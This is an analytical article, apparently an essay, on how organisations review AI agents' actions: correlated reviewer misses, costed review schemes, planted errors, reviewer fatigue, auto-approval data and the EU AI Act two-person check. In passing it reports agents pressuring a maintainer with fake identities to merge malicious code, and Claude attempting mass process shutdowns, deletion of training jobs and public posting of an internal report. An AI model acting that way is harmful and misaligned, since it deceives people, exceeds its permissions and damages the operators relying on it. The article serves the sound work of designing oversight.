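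Both options were defensible, so the specialists weren't making errors, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. The result still matters for double review. If two people use agents that favour the same option, and each follows the agent 86% of the time, they will agree on about 76% of decisions without conferring. A manager could easily mistake this agreement for two independent judgements.

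The remedy is to give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) argues for this based on an incident disclosed by the UK AI Security Institute. During a security test, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the change. The institute said that in several incidents it recorded, success or failure had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

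### Sorting actions by what can be undone

Few of an agent's actions need this kind of attention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified each action out of context. At that rate, a fleet of agents that takes 250,000 actions a day would take 2,000 irreversible ones, which a team of people could review.

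An organisation can sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much harm they could do.

| Action | Example | When to review | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little at stake | Editing a file in a test copy | Afterwards, on a sample | Automated checks and a small random audit |
| Easy to undo, much at stake | Changing prices in a live shop | Before release, or well before the chance to undo it expires | One reviewer, planted errors and a same-day audit |
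| Hard to undo, little at stake | Sending a routine email | Before sending, in batches | One reviewer or an AI reviewer, and a random audit |
| Hard to undo, much at stake | Deleting customer records | Always before the action | Two people who judge blind, from different evidence |

Rotation and calibration exercises apply to reviewers, not actions, so they can be used in any row. Shift rotation makes most sense when requests arrive at a pace the reviewer can't control, and assignment rotation makes most sense when one person has approved the same project's designs for months.

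Whether an action is easy to undo depends on how soon someone notices the error. If a company keeps backups for 7 days but audits deletions after 14, it can't restore anything the auditors find. Later work also makes an early mistake harder to correct. An agent that changes a database in the morning may have built 50 further steps on that change by the afternoon.

Engineers can often move an action into a safer row without using any reviewer time, for example by holding outgoing emails for an hour, keeping deleted records for a month, or having agents work on a copy until somebody accepts the result. Reviewers also need the power to use these options. Reid and colleagues recommend letting them pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools and roll back its actions, because a person who can only approve or reject can't do much about an error already under way.

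OpenAI sorts the actions of its coding agent, Codex, mainly by whether they stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative internal snapshot of 10,000 actions:

1. Codex took 9,280 actions inside the sandbox without asking anyone.
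2. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713.
3. It rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

At three minutes each, a person would need 36 hours to review 720 actions and nine minutes to review three. But the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If 1% of such approvals were harmful, people would have to audit about 230 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one.

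### What each scheme costs

This example assumes that sorting leaves 2,000 consequential actions a day, 20 of them harmful, that a review takes three minutes, and that a reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions. With two reviewers, it assumes that either can stop an action and that their misses have a correlation ρ of 0.3, slightly below the lowest estimate for English mammogram readers.

| Scheme | Hours a day | Harmful actions missed | Hours per harmful action stopped | Extra hours per extra one stopped |
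|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single review | 100 | 6.0 | 7.1 | – |
| Blind double review | 200 | 3.1 | 11.8 | 34 |
| Single review, with a second for the riskiest fifth | 120 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Single review with 40 planted errors | 102 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1 |

The joint-miss formula from double reading gives the share of harmful actions that two reviewers both miss as 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.21 = 15.3%. In the third row, the riskiest 400 actions are assumed to include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Two reviewers both miss 15.3% of those 16, or 2.4, and a single reviewer misses 30% of the other 4, or 1.2. In the last row, planting is assumed to raise the catch rate from 70% to 80%.

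The last column is the most useful for deciding what to add to single review. Full double review averages 11.8 hours per harmful action stopped, but that includes the 14 that one reviewer would have stopped anyway. The second reviewer spends 100 hours to stop about three more. If an hour of review costs $60, each extra action stopped costs about $2,000, compared with $510 if the second reviewer reads only the riskiest fifth. An organisation whose typical harmful action costs $300 to put right should therefore use neither form of second review.

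Planting looks by far the most efficient scheme, but that assumes an optimistic 10-point rise in detection. In the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, scattered plants raised detection by 5 and 8 percentage points when they made up a sixth of all trials. Here they make up only 2%, so a rise of 10 points would be surprising. On reading time alone, a rise of 1.2 points would still make planting as efficient as a second review of the riskiest fifth.

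Somebody also has to write the planted errors. If each takes 15 minutes and the team never reuses one, preparing 40 a day takes ten hours. This adds 6 hours of work for each additional harmful action stopped if planting raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points, and 30 hours if it raises the rate by 2. Reusing plants saves time, but reviewers may learn to recognise them.

The two less time-consuming additions can also be combined. If planting did raise the catch rate to 80%, and a second person reviewed the riskiest fifth, reviewers would miss about 2.2 harmful actions a day. This would take at most 124 hours of reading and would work better than full double review without plants, which takes 200 hours.

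An audit takes as much reviewer time as full double review for each missed action it finds, because it is the same work done on a sample. If second reviewers re-examined 5% of approved actions, they would spend five hours a day and find one missed harmful action about every seven days, or one per 34 hours of review. They would find it only after the harm was done.

The table leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly stops 2% of sound actions, one reviewer stops about 40 a day, and two could stop nearly 80. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to sort out, full double review could add nearly seven hours of work a day compared with single review, plus the time that agents spend waiting.

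### If misses overlap or the ranking is poor

The price of each extra catch rises steeply with the correlation between the two reviewers' misses.

| Correlation ρ | Missed with full double review | Extra hours per extra one stopped | Missed if only the riskiest fifth gets a second review | Extra hours per extra one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 24 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 34 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
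| 0.6 | 4.3 | 60 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 238 | 5.7 | 60 |

At ρ = 0.9, about the level Shen and colleagues' data imply for one AI model reviewing the same code twice, a full second review takes 100 hours and stops less than one extra harmful action every two days. Before paying for more review time, an organisation in that position should change what the second reviewer looks at.

A poor risk ranking wastes effort too. If the fifth of actions ranked riskiest contains only half of the harmful ones, giving that fifth a second review takes 14 extra hours for each additional harmful action stopped, instead of 8.5. If it contains only a fifth of them, as with random selection, it takes 34 hours, the same as reviewing every action twice. A poor ranking isn't dangerous, because every action still gets at least one review.

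The ranking matters much more if the organisation stops reviewing the lower-ranked actions. Two reviewers who both read only the 400 actions ranked riskiest would need 40 hours in total and miss 6.4 harmful actions. One reviewer reading all 2,000 would take 100 hours and miss 6.0, so with a good ranking the pair gives nearly the same protection in less than half the time. But if those 400 actions include only half of the harmful ones, the pair would miss 11.5.

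Checking the ranking is slow because, if it works as assumed, only 4 of the 1,600 low-risk actions (one in 400) are harmful. To have a 90% chance of finding one, auditors who recognise every harmful action would have to read about 920 low-risk actions, which takes 46 hours. They can spread this work over several weeks, but should finish it before anyone cancels the first review.

The 70% catch rate is the most doubtful assumption. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, single review would stop fewer than 3 of the 20 harmful actions and take 37 hours for each one stopped. A full second review would take another 61 hours for each additional action stopped. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands. People had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through.

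Developers on real projects may do better, but an organisation should measure its reviewers' catch rate before hiring more of them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The costings also assume that a reviewer is as good on the 200th action as on the second. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if that is false. The simulation had no human participants and worked like this:

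1. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult. Of these, 83 were risky enough to need approval or blocking.
2. A program called a guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allowed actions below a threshold and escalated the others to a simulated reviewer.
3. The reviewer was perfectly reliable at first but became less so after a set number of reviews.
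4. Turan counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them, and then repeated the simulation with other thresholds.

If *ℓ* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

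| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions to the human reviewer makes the system safer up to a point, and less safe beyond it. A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions through itself, but one that escalates too much tires the reviewer before many of the dangerous actions arrive.

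Turan says that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people. The curve is steep, whereas in the English breast screening trial, readers' detection did not decline over batches with a median of 35 women. The share of dangerous actions is also unusually high, at two-thirds compared with 1% in the costing above. When nearly all the extra escalations are harmless, each one uses up attention and is less likely to catch a dangerous action, which makes selective review more attractive if people do tire.

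The simulated reviewer also never rests or hands over to someone else. If five fresh reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, shared the 125 actions, none of them would tire, and escalating everything would be safest. The limit therefore applies to how much each person reviews between rests, and an organisation can raise the total by adding people or spreading the work over more time.

Suppose the organisation in the costing example has only ten reviewers. If they share all 2,000 actions, each reads for ten hours a day. If they read only the riskiest 1,000, and those include 18 of the 20 harmful ones, each reads for five hours and together they stop 12.6 harmful actions. Reading all 2,000 would stop more only if they caught over 63% of the harmful actions across the ten-hour day.

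Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. When requests exceed this maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To judge whether the maximum is right, managers can track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

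### Breaks, rotation and missed plants

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep reviewers below such a limit. Organisations would enforce breaks and split long or high-stakes supervision into shifts, so that nobody has to do it all alone. They would also rotate people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Working without AI is meant to preserve the skill reviewers need to recognise a bad result.

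The proposal that a missed planted error could trigger a break, rotation or retraining needs careful design, because good reviewers miss some too. If 20 reviewers split 40 planted errors a day equally, each sees two. A reviewer who consistently catches 70% of them will miss at least one on 51% of days, so a rule that reacts to every miss would mostly respond to chance.

Waiting for three misses in a row works better. A reviewer who catches 70% has a 2.7% chance of missing any given three, while one whose catch rate has dropped to 30% has a 34% chance. But three plants take a day and a half to arrive, and a tired reviewer will have slept by then. Missed plants can therefore help a manager decide whom to reassign or retrain, but breaks have to follow a schedule instead.

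If reviewers rest for ten minutes in every hour, 100 hours of reading take 120 paid hours. The extra 20 hours could instead be spent on a second review of the riskiest fifth of the material. To achieve as much as that second review, the breaks would have to raise the catch rate from 70% to about 82%. Such a gain is plausible for reviewers who must keep up with a fast stream of requests, but less so for those who already set their own pace.

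Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the objections that monitoring is surveillance and that reviewers may game it. These problems make each other worse, since reviewers who fear for their jobs have the strongest reason to game the test. An organisation could reduce this fear by showing individual results only to the reviewer and a scheduler, giving managers the team's rate, and deleting the records after a few weeks. But this would also make it harder to deal with a reviewer who persistently doesn't read the material.

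Other proposals in the paper need no monitoring. Organisations should drop targets that reward people for approving a lot of work. If reviewers have a quota of 200 actions a day, a break only leaves them less time to read each one. Organisations should also not let anyone review an action if they would benefit from its approval.

Careless approval may also affect the agents. Developers sometimes train models on users' reactions. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident summaries that hide problems. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a risk but have not measured it.

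### How experienced users supervise

Mitchell and colleagues question whether users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, as some people expect. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they argue, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that users do change how they supervise, but don't show whether their supervision improves.

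People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and stop). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

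That reading is reasonable, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so switching to automatic approval is likely to raise the number of interruptions even if the person is no more attentive. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who gave up after ten.

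The agent can direct some of the reviewer's attention itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The reviewer doesn't have to search for the points the agent raises this way. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, so an organisation can't use these questions in place of audits.

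People are also less involved in harder tasks. Among customer-built agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is one more reason to review at a few chosen points.

Anthropic collected these data before it made automatic approval the default in August 2026. *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The company also re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the gap doesn't show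 that switching to automatic approval would have prevented the harm.

### Where the law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

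The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. These are some of the most likely uses of the technology, so the protection will depend heavily on each country's law. The check was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027.

Both people have to confirm the match, so the rule protects against false identification but not against missed suspects. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, two independent people would both do so for 1%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 3.7%. "Separately" suggests independent judgements, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests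 that it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

An organisation can apply the same rule to an agent's most dangerous actions, but it should also add blinding and have each person record the evidence they checked.

### What the labs disclose about their own review

Trębacz and colleagues report that by April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI relied on automatic review, and that sessions in this mode stopped for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Anthropic uses its own automatic mode by default for all internal work with Claude Code. From August to December 2025, its staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

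Anthropic has also described three actions that its classifier stopped internally. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, Claude had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public code-sharing site. These cases show that the classifier can stop serious harm, but because they are all successes, they don't show how much it misses.

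Neither company appears to have published how often its own staff catch planted errors during ordinary work. Anthropic's 1,053 testers came from an outside vendor. There also seems to be no public information on how long staff supervise agents at a stretch, how often they change assignments, which actions need a second person, or what share of automatic approvals a person later audits.

Without such figures, outsiders can't repeat the costing above for a real lab. They would need the number of consequential actions a day, the share that a person sees beforehand, that person's catch rate, and the delay before an auditor reads a sample of the rest. OpenAI's snapshot comes closest to providing the share seen beforehand, with 3 actions in 10,000 stopping for a person.
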